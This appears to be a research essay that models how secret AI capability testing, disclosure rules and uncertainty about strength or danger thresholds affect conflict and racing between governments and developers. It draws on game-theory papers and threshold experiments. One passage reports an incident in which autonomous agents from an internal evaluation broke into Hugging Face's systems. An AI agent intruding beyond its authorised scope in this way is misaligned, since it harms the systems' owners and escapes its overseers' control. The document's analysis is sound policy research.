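The danger is easy to see in the example. Suppose that neither government knows whether A's system works, but B suspects that A has secretly found out. Let r be the probability B gives to this. B can now expect to meet an A that knows its system works, an A that knows it doesn't, or an A that knows nothing. These require at least 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. B's average payoffs are:

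Offer 0.6: 0.4

Offer 0.4: 0.6 − 0.2r

Offer 0.2: 0.4 + 0.1r

A knows nothing, so fighting is worth 0.4 to it. If r is below two thirds, B does best by offering 0.4, and A accepts. If r is above two thirds, B does best by offering 0.2, and A rejects the offer and fights, even though neither side has any private information about the system.

A could truthfully say that it doesn't know whether its system works. But an A that knew its system didn't work would make the same claim to get 0.4 instead of 0.2, so B has no reason to believe it. Verification would be valuable here, even though inspectors would have no hidden test result to find. They would have to convince B that A hadn't run the test.

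When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a rival government might have taken the statement at face value, or it might have suspected that OpenAI already knew the answer. The rival couldn't tell from the announcement alone whether OpenAI was really uncertain.

### What public demonstrations can do

When both sides see the evidence at the same time, this kind of suspicion doesn't arise, at least about what the evidence was. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) gives two historical examples. European countries sent military observers to the American Civil War, and observers treated the air battles of the 1982 Lebanon War as evidence about how American and Soviet aircraft compared.

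When nobody has private information, a public demonstration changes only the terms of the deal. Suppose A and B hold a public trial of A's system, and the trial gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the trial goes well, both raise their estimate of A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.58, and B offers 0.48 instead of 0.40. If it goes badly, B offers 0.32, and A accepts either offer.

When A already knows whether its system works, the same trial can reduce the risk of conflict. If the trial goes well, B thinks there is a 70% chance that the system works. This is just above the two-thirds threshold, so B offers 0.6 and there is peace. If the trial goes badly, B still offers 0.2, but there is only a 30% chance that A is strong enough to refuse. The overall chance of conflict falls from 50% to 15%.

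A trial can also start a conflict that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 70% chance that A's system works. Without a trial, B plays safe and offers 0.6. With a trial, there is a 42% chance of a bad result, which would lower B's estimate to 50% and lead it to offer 0.2. If the system did work, A would then fight. The trial therefore raises the chance of conflict from zero to 21%.

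Fey shows that this can happen in a more general model. One government makes an offer without knowing its chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1, while its opponent knows the true figure. With total conflict costs of 0.2, as in the example above, his formulas give an 80% chance of war. If the first government sees one piece of bad news about its strength, it becomes less uncertain and reduces its demand from 0.9 of the prize to 0.7 (when each side's cost is 0.1). But its average chance of winning has fallen from one half to one third, so the new demand is still too high, and the chance of war rises to 84%. After good news, the chance of war falls to about 67%. The news therefore lowers the risk on average but raises it half the time.

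Fey also shows that the risk of war approaches zero if the government receives enough of these signals. Rivals in AI may never collect enough evidence, because what they collect is about particular models, which developers replace within months.

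## How secret testing creates private information

A government that doesn't know how well its AI system works can test it without telling anyone. Two governments that start out equally ignorant may therefore fail to reach a deal they would otherwise have made, either because one has learned more or because the other suspects it has.

An earlier paper, *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, showed how states can create this problem by arming. In its models, two states with no private information invest in their militaries before they bargain, and each has reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even at the risk of war. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies states that secretly learn how strong they already are. It gives the example of Russia, which held its 1999 Zapad military exercises partly to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should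 be.

In their model, two states start out not knowing how strong one of them is. That state can pay to find out, and its rival doesn't see whether it paid or what it learned. The rival then makes a single offer, and the state either accepts it or goes to war.

### A secret test

In the dispute between A and B, A's chance of winning is 0.7 if its AI system works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. When neither side could find out which case was true, B offered 0.4 and A accepted.

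Suppose A can run a secret test that always gives the right answer. If B still offers 0.4, A can accept when the system doesn't work and fight for 0.6 when it does. That averages 0.5, so the test is worth 0.1 to A. Information helps A most when it would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and fighting, and B's offer leaves an untested A indifferent. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that, in general in their model, the best offer to an uninformed rival is also the one that gives it the strongest incentive to become informed.

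If B were sure that A had tested, it would offer 0.2, as it did when only A knew the truth, and A would again average 0.4. An untested A would reject 0.2 and fight, which is also worth 0.4 on average. A would gain nothing from the test, so it wouldn't pay for it.

A has a reason to run a test only if B expects it not to, so B can't be sure whether A has run one. B prefers to offer 0.4 if it thinks the probability of a test is below two thirds and 0.2 if it thinks the probability is higher, just as when it suspected that A had secretly found out the truth. At exactly two thirds, the two offers are equally good for B.

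The test is worth 0.1 to A if B offers 0.4 and nothing if B offers 0.2. If the test costs 0.05, A is therefore indifferent about running it only when B makes each offer half the time. In equilibrium, B does this and A tests two-thirds of the time. The probabilities can also describe how unsure each government is about what the other will do, so neither has to choose at random.

| B's offer | A tested and the system works | A tested and it doesn't work | A didn't test |
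|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Conflict | Deal | Deal |
| 0.2 | Conflict | Deal | Conflict |

Each column has a probability of one third, so the chance of conflict is one third after the higher offer and two thirds after the lower one. The overall chance is one half. Some of these conflicts happen because B makes an offer meant for a government that has tested to one that hasn't.

A gains nothing from being able to test secretly. Its average payoff is still 0.4 after paying for its tests, while B's falls from 0.6 to about 0.47. The governments' combined payoff would be higher if A couldn't test, but A can't credibly promise not to. If B believed the promise and offered 0.4, A would gain by breaking it.

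### Why moderate costs bring the most conflict

The chance of conflict depends on what the test costs.

| Cost of the test | Chance that A tests | Chance that B offers 0.4 | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 67% | 90% | 37% |
| More than 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the test costs more than 0.1, nobody tests and there is peace. If the test were free and B knew that A had run it, the chance of conflict would be 50%, lower than when the test costs 0.01. A small cost makes B unsure whether A has tested, and B's low offers then provoke an A that hasn't tested as well as a strong one.

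The example allows for only two levels of strength. In the paper's model, A's payoff from fighting can be anything between a lowest value L and a highest value H, with every value equally likely. Let d be H − L, which measures how uncertain both sides are before any test. If A expects an offer of x, the value of a test is the smaller of:

(x − L)² / 2d and (H − x)² / 2d

The first expression is A's gain from learning that it is weak and should accept an offer it would otherwise have rejected. The second is its gain from learning that it is strong and should fight instead of accepting. The two are equal when the offer is the midpoint between L and H, which is what B offers an untested A. The test is then worth d/8.

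If the test costs more than d/8, A never tests and there is no war. If it costs so little that A would run it even when B makes the offer meant for a rival that has tested, A always tests. At costs between these limits, A tests some of the time, and B can't tell whether A has tested.

Both rows of the table use the paper's formulas with the same conflict costs, 0.1 each, and an average chance of winning of 0.5. In both, A's strength affects its chance of winning but not its costs.

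| A's possible chance of winning | A always tests below | A never tests above | Chance of war if A always tests | Highest chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 33% | About 43% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 67% | About 68% |

Both peaks occur in the middle range of costs, but for different reasons. When uncertainty is low, B can secure peace with a fairly small concession, so it offers a tested A more than an untested one. As testing gets more expensive, A tests less and B offers less. The lower offers raise the risk of war more than the reduced testing lowers it, until A stops testing and the risk drops to zero.

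When uncertainty is high, B would have to concede a lot to satisfy every possible A, so it offers a tested A less than an untested one. Risk is highest just after testing becomes too expensive for A to do every time, because B still almost always makes the low offer, and an untested A rejects it. The effect is small in the second row because A still tests 96% of the time at that point.

The order of moves matters too. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that if B made its offer before A decided whether to test, as might happen at a scheduled summit, B could offer A enough to keep it from testing. In the example with a test that costs 0.05, B would offer 0.5. Testing would then gain A 0.05 on average, which only equals the cost of the test, so A may as well accept without testing. A gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, B gets 0.5 instead of 0.47, and there is no conflict. This works only if the test costs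 at least about 0.033. If it cost less, B would prefer to make a low offer and let A test before deciding whether to accept.

### When more uncertainty brings peace

When nobody could test, B offered 0.4 whether the two possible values for A's chance of winning were 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.1 and 0.9. When A can test in secret, the test is worth 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so A will run some tests in the second case that it would skip in the first. More shared uncertainty therefore makes it more likely that one side will end up with private information.

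In the paper's model, greater uncertainty usually raises the risk of war. It can reduce the risk when A is mainly unsure about its own costs of war rather than its chance of winning, its uncertainty is already high, and the test has a moderate cost. Greater uncertainty can then lead A to test every time. Sometimes A learns that war would be costlier than it thought, and it accepts a low offer that it would otherwise have rejected.

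The effect is modest in one of the paper's illustrations, where the average cost of war is 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B, and a test costs 0.05. According to the formulas, the chance of war drops from about 71% to 67% when d reaches 0.9. But war never happens here if d is below 0.4, so only people who are already very uncertain could benefit from more uncertainty.

The exception also depends on the strange assumption that A could benefit from the fighting itself, perhaps because a war would be popular at home. At that level of uncertainty, A's cost of war could be as low as −0.35, and in a third of the possible cases A's benefit from fighting is so large that no deal suits both sides.

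The exception probably matters less for AI capabilities than for politics. A government may be unsure how voters would react to a war, but their reaction mostly affects its own payoff. It may also be unsure how well its AI system would work in a conflict, and the system's performance affects its rival just as much. Gibilisco and colleagues find that more uncertainty of this second kind never reduces the chance of war.

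Denis Tchaouchev studied the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century and found that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict, while later demonstrations in battle reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cannons may have changed warfare in other ways too.

### Tests that rivals can see

A's incentive to test in the main example depends on secrecy. If B can see whether A has tested, even without seeing the result, it offers 0.2 to a tested A and 0.4 to an untested one. A's average payoff is 0.4 either way, before the 0.05 cost of testing, so A doesn't test and the two sides make a deal.

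This result depends on the accuracy of the test. If the test is right only 70% of the time, B would make its safe offer of 0.48 if it knew A had tested, and A would accept whatever the result. An untested A would still get 0.40. A would therefore test openly if the test cost less than 0.08, and there would be no conflict.

If A can run the same inaccurate test in secret at a cost of 0.02, conflict becomes possible. A tests 57% of the time, B offers 0.40 half the time and 0.48 the other half, and they fight 14% of the time. Here, conflict is more likely when B is unsure whether A has tested than when B knows it has.

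Gibilisco and colleagues think a state could plausibly publicise its military exercises or intelligence work while keeping what it learned secret, but they find it much less plausible that a state could prove its ignorance when ignorance would get it a better offer. A developer faces the same difficulty, because it can publish a list of the tests it ran but the list doesn't prove that it ran no others.

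Developers already publish reports that describe some of their tests but leave out some of the results. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* points out that Google DeepMind reported hacking tests without giving the thresholds it used to judge them. For one set of tests, Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A rival reading these reports would know that both companies had run tests, but would know only roughly what they had found.

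### How disclosure duties can reduce testing

If governments expose tests or force developers to disclose the results, they may also make testing less attractive. In the main example, A loses its only reason to test. That helps the bargain, but the test might have revealed that the system was dangerous.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies this problem in consumer markets, using a model in which firms can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Without a duty to disclose, a firm can publish good results and keep bad ones to itself. If it must disclose what it learns, it cannot hide bad results, so it has less reason to investigate.

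An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Customers value a product at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common. The product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause every buyer $40 of harm. At the most profitable price, the firm earns $25 per potential customer when everyone knows the product is harmless, $9 when everyone knows it is harmful, and $16 when nobody knows which it is.

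If the firm must disclose its results, it earns an average of $17 by testing, only $1 more than it earns without testing. If it can keep bad results secret and customers don't expect it to test, it earns $25 after a good result and still earns $16 after a bad one. That averages $20.50, so the test is worth $4.50. Customers who expect firms to test will be suspicious of a firm that reports no results, but this suspicion also hurts a firm that hasn't tested, so the test is still worth at least $4.50.

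Customers benefit by another $0.50 on average from knowing the truth, so the information is worth $1.50 to the firm and its customers together. All of these amounts are per potential customer.

| Cost of the test | Worth running for society? | Firm must disclose | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | Yes | Tests | Tests |
| $1.20 | Yes | Doesn't test | Tests |
| $3.00 | No | Doesn't test | Tests |

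At $1.20, the duty to disclose stops firms from running a worthwhile test, so customers learn nothing. Without the duty, every firm tests and customers know it, so they learn every result, correctly taking silence to mean that the product is harmful. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described this paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

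At $3.00, voluntary disclosure leads the firm to spend twice what the information is worth. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, emphasised this kind of waste and concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know. His later paper with Polinsky found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better. Firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, so customers hear more good news, which may be worth more to them than the bad news firms suppress.

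The argument for compulsory disclosure also weakens if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty to disclose then no longer gives the best possible outcome, and that a voluntary rule can sometimes do better. AI developers are in this position because they have their training records before they run any safety tests.

A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for heavier riders, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes,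 but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

AI tests are even harder to specify, since the result can depend on the prompt, the computing budget and the harness, which is the software around the model. A developer could honestly run a hacking test that a regulator requires and still miss what the model can do, because it didn't try the right harness.

### How far AI tests resemble weapons tests

Model evaluations share the main features of the tests in the paper. A developer has to run tests to learn how strong its own system is, though *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that even testing doesn't always settle the question. Developers can also run tests without outsiders knowing.

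One such test became public in July 2026. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible came from an internal evaluation and used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

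The analogy is weakest on the reasons for testing. In the paper, a state tests only to decide whether to accept an offer, so it stops when testing no longer helps it bargain. Developers also test to find dangers, meet legal requirements and show customers what a model can do, and they would run many of these tests even if no rival government existed.

Suppose A's test costs 0.05 but also gives it 0.08 in safety and commercial benefits. A now tests regardless of what B does. B knows this and offers 0.2, and the two sides fight half the time. Showing B only that A has tested changes nothing, because B already assumed it, but showing B the result prevents the conflict. A still tests because the other benefits exceed the cost. Disclosure duties are therefore least likely to discourage the tests that developers have the strongest independent reasons to run.

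*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may develop safety tests to improve their reputations or satisfy regulators, and that either motive could lead them to make the tests too easy. Outside testers might also make their tests too easy if companies prefer to work with less demanding testers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers may not want to disclose stress-test results that reveal weak safeguards.

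A disclosure duty may therefore affect how carefully developers test more than whether they test. This could still leave dangers undiscovered. In the earlier example of a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, a clean result on a very reliable test cut the chance to about 3%. If the developer tests less carefully and the test catches only half of dangerous models, a clean result cuts the chance only to 25%.

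Publishing results can also change what other companies do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that companies could learn from a rival's results that they are falling behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that mandatory reporting could instead deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Both effects are possible, and they may depend on whether the report goes to a rival, which learns how far ahead the developer is, or to a regulator, which can ask why the developer skipped a test.

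*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends that companies disclose to approved government bodies what their models can do before and after they add safeguards. Reporting only to these bodies should harm a developer less than publishing, because customers and competitors wouldn't see bad results, so it should discourage fewer tests. But in a dispute between countries, the company's government would then hold the private information, and the rival government would still have to guess what the tests had found.

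## Whether finding out makes restraint easier

In a race, unlike a dispute over a fixed prize, each side can improve its chance of winning by taking more risks. AI rivals may not know which of them is ahead or how far they can go before the technology becomes dangerous. In models of such races, learning who is ahead often leads rivals to take more risks. Learning where the danger begins can help them stop, but in experiments it helped only when people knew that point quite precisely.

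### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a research capability, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It is called strength here because it is the team's ability to build AI, not what its AI systems can do.

Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

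Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's strength, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own strength. In the third, every team knows the strength of all teams. The results below are for two teams with strengths between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9.

If nobody knows the teams' capabilities, both teams choose the same level of safety, s. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d. These effects balance when s = μ/(2e), which is 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%.

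If each team knows only its own strength, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e). A team with a strength of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.26. The stronger team wins, and its strength averages 0.96, two thirds of the maximum. Its average safety level is 0.96/1.9, or about 0.505, so the risk of disaster is 49.5%.

If everyone knows everything, the stronger team again wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the weaker team would have to reduce its own safety so much to overtake it that winning wouldn't be worth the risk. The winner's safety is only 0.11 when its lead is 0.1, and it takes no risk at all when its lead is 0.9 or more. The average risk is again 49.5%.

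Other numbers give quite different comparisons. The risks in this table come from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Range of strength | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 0 to 1.44 | 0.9 | 68% | 74% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 17% | 74% | 48% |

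Ignorance is safest in every row, but it helps much less with five teams than with two. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge when strength varies a lot, and better when strength varies little and enmity is low.

### Why ignorance is safer in this model

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skipping safety precautions. Each one it skips improves its chance of winning, and the lower safety matters to it only if it wins, which it rarely will.

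Strong teams also take more risks when each team knows its own strength than when none does. Stronger teams that know their strength use some of their advantage to be safer, so the teams' performances are closer together. In the two-team example, performance varies over a range of about 0.68 instead of 1.44. Giving up a little safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning by about twice as much as it would if no team knew its strength. Even the strongest possible team accepts a 24% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for every team when nobody knows.

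Both teams would be better off if neither knew its strength. Each team's average payoff is 0.44 when nobody knows and about 0.28 in the other two cases. But if one team could secretly learn its own strength while its rival kept choosing a safety level of 0.8, it could adjust its safety to its strength and raise its average payoff from 0.44 to about 0.47. The teams therefore have the same problem as governments that can test in secret, because each gains by finding out something that both would be better off not knowing.

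Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers know what resources and knowledge they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work, so they are in effect ignorant of their strength. Companies that have since built several generations of leading models must have a better idea of how they compare with others.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats total ignorance as an extreme case because states are likely to have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. Neither paper analyzes what happens when teams have only a rough idea of their own strength, which is probably the most realistic case for AI.

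### When public knowledge helps

In the original model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win, and the results approach those of the original model.

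Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, however much luck is involved. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness. The table uses their model with strengths from 0 to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if both know they are exactly level |
|---|---|---|---|
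| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% | 89% |
| No luck | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The last column is the worst case for public knowledge. Two states that know they are level can each win by cutting slightly more corners than the other, so they push each other towards no safety at all. This depends on small leads mattering. When luck plays a bigger part, cutting corners helps a state less, and states that are level become much safer.

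Public knowledge also helps even when the race isn't close. If both states learn that one is far ahead, each has less reason to take risks. A state that knows only that it is weak itself may still take them, because its rival could be just as weak.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with the values in the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When there is no luck, the risks are nearly equal, at 49.48% and 49.47%. Private knowledge would have a clearer advantage if strength varied more, as in the third row of the earlier table.

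One historical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public information might have slowed the race by showing that the United States had a large lead.

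The space race is their example of the opposite effect. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions. The missile case also fits the model awkwardly, because the United States had a false belief about its rival, whereas states in the model have accurate beliefs about how strong a rival is likely to be.

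It isn't clear whether finding out makes restraint easier or harder in the AI race. Developers publish many test scores, so rivals know roughly how their released models compare, and the leading developers may learn that they are close. Learning this would be dangerous if a lead of a few months decided who won, but much less so if the follower could catch up later or still do well in second place.

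The low risks when nobody knows anyone's strength also depend on the loser doing no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which both states run dangerous tests, so overall safety depends on both states' precautions. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If both contribute equally to safety and there is no luck, their formula gives a 56% risk of disaster under the same ignorance, up from 20%. This version may suit AI better, because a company can cause an accident with an experimental model whether or not it is winning.

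### Uncertainty about the technology

Some uncertainty is about how the technology works rather than who is stronger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study whether two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state can pause, which removes its risk of causing a disaster, or race, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins.

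Roussel and colleagues include a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, the state with the better performance almost always wins, but when it is high, the outcome is harder to predict and racing improves a state's chances by less. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a disaster to be much worse than losing.

The table applies their formulas to two equally strong states in a race where the loser gets nothing. It shows how bad a disaster would have to be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for a pause to make sense.

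| Technological uncertainty | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Doubling the uncertainty makes a pause much easier to sustain. If both states think a disaster would be as bad as a safe win would be good, they can both pause at the higher level of uncertainty but not at the lower one. Even then, they need to trust each other, because each would still race if it expected the other to.

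Both states in the model know exactly which of them is stronger, so this result does not show that ignorance helps restraint. The uncertainty plays the same mathematical role as luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with σ equal to 1/m. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, expect that uncertainty about relative strength would also make a pause easier, but they leave this for future work.

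Research that makes progress more predictable could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an example of this in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States and Britain were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending rose sharply, though the United States had also entered the war by then.

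Scaling laws could have a similar effect on AI. If developers know how much a model will improve with more computing power, they can be more confident that spending more will put them ahead. But they can forecast a model's average error much better than its particular abilities, so they may still be unsure what the lead would be worth.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The models so far leave out how far developers can go before AI becomes dangerous. The closest experiments come from research on climate change, where countries may need to stay below a tipping point without knowing exactly where it is.

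Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known tipping point helps because the threat of catastrophe then enforces an agreement. If every country does just enough to avoid the catastrophe, any country that does less brings it on itself as well as on the others.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten and weren't told that the game was about climate change. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips a student bought cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

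Before buying any chips, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to contribute. In one version, the group knew it needed 150 chips. In the others, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. Every value in these ranges was equally likely, and a computerised wheel chose the numbers after the students had bought their chips.

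| What was uncertain | Groups that were sure to avoid the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four suffered the loss.

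The students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged when they knew the threshold, compared with 18% when only the threshold was uncertain.

### How precise the knowledge has to be

The students weren't simply confused by uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips. A student who also buys 15 ends up with €32.50, including the €20, while one who buys none ends up with €22.75 because the group misses the threshold.

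With a threshold between 100 and 200, the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, which leaves each member with €30. But each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. The chip also earns that student €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer, so each student does better by letting the others pay.

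If the range is narrower, each chip reduces the risk by more. Let X be the loss from a catastrophe, c the cost of an expensive chip, b what a chip pays its buyer, and w the width of the range. Students have reason to keep buying expensive chips as long as:

w ≤ X / (c − b)

In the experiment, this limit is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether behaviour changes at this limit by comparing five versions of the game, all with an average threshold of 150.

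| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that were sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decides the outcome | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same games and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The three new versions fit the prediction well. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't guaranteed to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

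Finding out more may therefore not make restraint easier until much of the uncertainty is gone. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four fifths of the uncertainty, but no group avoided the loss at either width. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference.

This suggests that AI developers could learn a lot about where the danger begins and still fail to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may come too late to be useful. The same could happen with AI. OpenAI had already built Astra when it learned from tests that the model might be at the Critical level for hacking.

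However, the limit of 15.8 chips depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the cost of preventing it. If the loss in the experiment had been €95 instead of €15, the formula would predict cooperation even with a threshold between 100 and 200. People who think an AI disaster could kill everyone should therefore expect rivals who share that view to tolerate much more uncertainty than the students did.

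### How an AI threshold differs

In the chip game, the outcome depends on the total contribution, so one person can make up for another. But in AI, the outcome may depend on the most advanced developer alone, so the risk remains if one company stops and another continues.

Suppose a single developer can advance in equal steps. It gains 1 from each step and would lose 20 by crossing an unknown danger threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the first step carries a 1% risk, or an expected loss of 0.2, so the developer takes it. Each step it survives leaves fewer places where the threshold could be, which makes the next step riskier. The developer stops when only 20 steps are left. At the start, it had an 80% chance of causing a disaster before reaching that point.

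| Steps where the threshold might be | Steps taken | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% |

Here, once the range is narrower than 100 steps, better information helps gradually rather than suddenly at one point. The developer also has no rival, so all the danger comes from its willingness to gamble on an uncertain threshold.

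*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a rival firm. Both firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced one. Neither knows where the danger threshold is, but both know how likely a disaster is at each level of technology. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm profits from getting ahead.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. In one of the paper's examples, the risk per unit of time starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms can continue to about 3.5. The paper's formulas give a chance of disaster before stopping of about 44% in the first case and 78% in the second.

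Learning more about the danger changes when the firms stop. If they found out the risk was twice as high as expected at every level, they would stop by 1.7 instead of 3.5. If it were half as high, they could continue to 5.2. Learning that the danger is greater than expected therefore makes both firms more cautious, unlike learning who is ahead.

This is more encouraging than the chip game, because the firms can restrain themselves without knowing where the threshold is. But the firms agree on the odds and see each other stop, whereas the students each chose once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms may race until disaster strikes if each learns of the other's decision slowly enough, or if each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops.

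The students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the risk at every level. Real AI developers disagree about the probabilities, so a company that thinks the threshold is far away will see no reason to stop when a more worried rival stops.

### Agreeing before or after learning

Governments can negotiate an agreement now or wait until they know more. Waiting lets them choose better terms, but it also reveals who would gain and who would lose.

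In an invented example, three countries consider a limit that would cost each of them 4. The limit would bring benefits of 2, 6 and 10, but nobody yet knows which country would get which. Each expects a benefit of 6, so all three have reason to sign. Once they find out, the country with the smallest benefit would lose 2 by signing and would refuse unless the others compensated it.

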